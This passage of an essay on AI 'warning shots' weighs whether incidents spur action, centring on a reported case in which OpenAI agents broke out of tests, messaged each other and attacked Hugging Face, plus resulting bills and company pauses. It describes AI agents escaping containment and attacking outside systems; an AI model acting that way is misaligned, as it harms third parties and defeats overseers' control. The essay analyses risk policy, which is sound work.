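Soares acknowledged that Covid is only one example. Governments have sometimes responded better, and the post mentions CFCs and the ban on biological weapons as possible cases. CFCs are the better example, since the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons ban. The response to Covid may also have been slow rather than absent, as the American restrictions on dangerous research in 2025 suggest, though a five-year delay could still be fatal with AI.

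*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt that gave people time to stop it, so any warning would have to come from a weaker AI. People could easily draw the wrong lesson from such a warning. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next attack.

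During the July incident, Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself because the government had made companies limit what those models could do in cybersecurity, so it used Chinese models instead. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to develop and share open tools for AI security. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance mostly as lobbying for open models. The alliance's members may be right that defenders need better tools, but they took the incident as a reason to spread AI more widely, while Amodei took it as a reason to slow down.

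*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists conditions an event must meet before it leads to effective action. It applies them to pandemics, military uses and attacks on infrastructure, but leaves escaped AI systems for later work. The Hugging Face incident meets some of these conditions.

| Condition | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| It comes early enough | Possibly, depending on how fast AI improves |
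| It makes a strong impression | On experts, but much less on the public |
| It is sudden | Yes, the main attack took about three days |
| It is unexpected | Yes for many people, though not for everyone |
| People attribute it to AI | Partly, since many blame OpenAI instead |
| It turns people against further development | Some people, while others want more AI for defence |
| A policy is ready | Yes, several are |

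The Hugging Face incident's biggest shortcoming as a warning was probably that it didn't make a strong impression. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline. Drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. Attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 were technically more sophisticated, but the power cuts lasted only hours and few people outside security remember them. The Hugging Face incident was even harder for ordinary people to notice.

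The writer Jon Stokes argues that the agents mostly behaved as anyone should have expected. Mowshowitz replies that if companies can expect their models to break out of tests and attack strangers, they should also expect worse from more capable models trained in the same way.

*Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful about what incidents can do. Governments find it hard to regulate a danger that exists only in forecasts, but after an incident they can respond to something that has happened and discuss measures that had looked politically impossible. The AI researcher John Steidley made a similar point to the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ, in an article that IT Brief republished. He said it was fortunate that people had a chance to respond before anyone was severely harmed.

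On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, citing the incident. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. OpenAI stopped work on the experimental model and delayed its next public model, Astra, which it has since released. The incident also helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down.

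Soares was therefore too pessimistic if the claim is that a warning shot changes nothing. The claim that it changes too little has held up better, because by early December no agreement or law required a company to slow down. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes its writer's long-held expectation that politicians and the public would react once the danger became real. It maintains that expectation after the incident, but reports that society was mostly not waking up to the danger.

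People could make better use of the next warning by deciding beforehand how to respond. When asteroid 2024 YR4's chance of hitting Earth passed 1%, nobody had to argue about whether that was serious enough, because astronomers had settled the question years earlier. On 27 June the staff on call at OpenAI had to judge for themselves what to make of agents that were sending each other messages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026) describes a framework for tracking such signs and reporting them to policymakers. A company could also commit to stopping a test whenever agents get past a barrier, and to telling an outside body within a few days. A fixed rule would make it harder for staff to treat each new failure as only slightly worse than the last, as NASA's engineers did with the O-rings.
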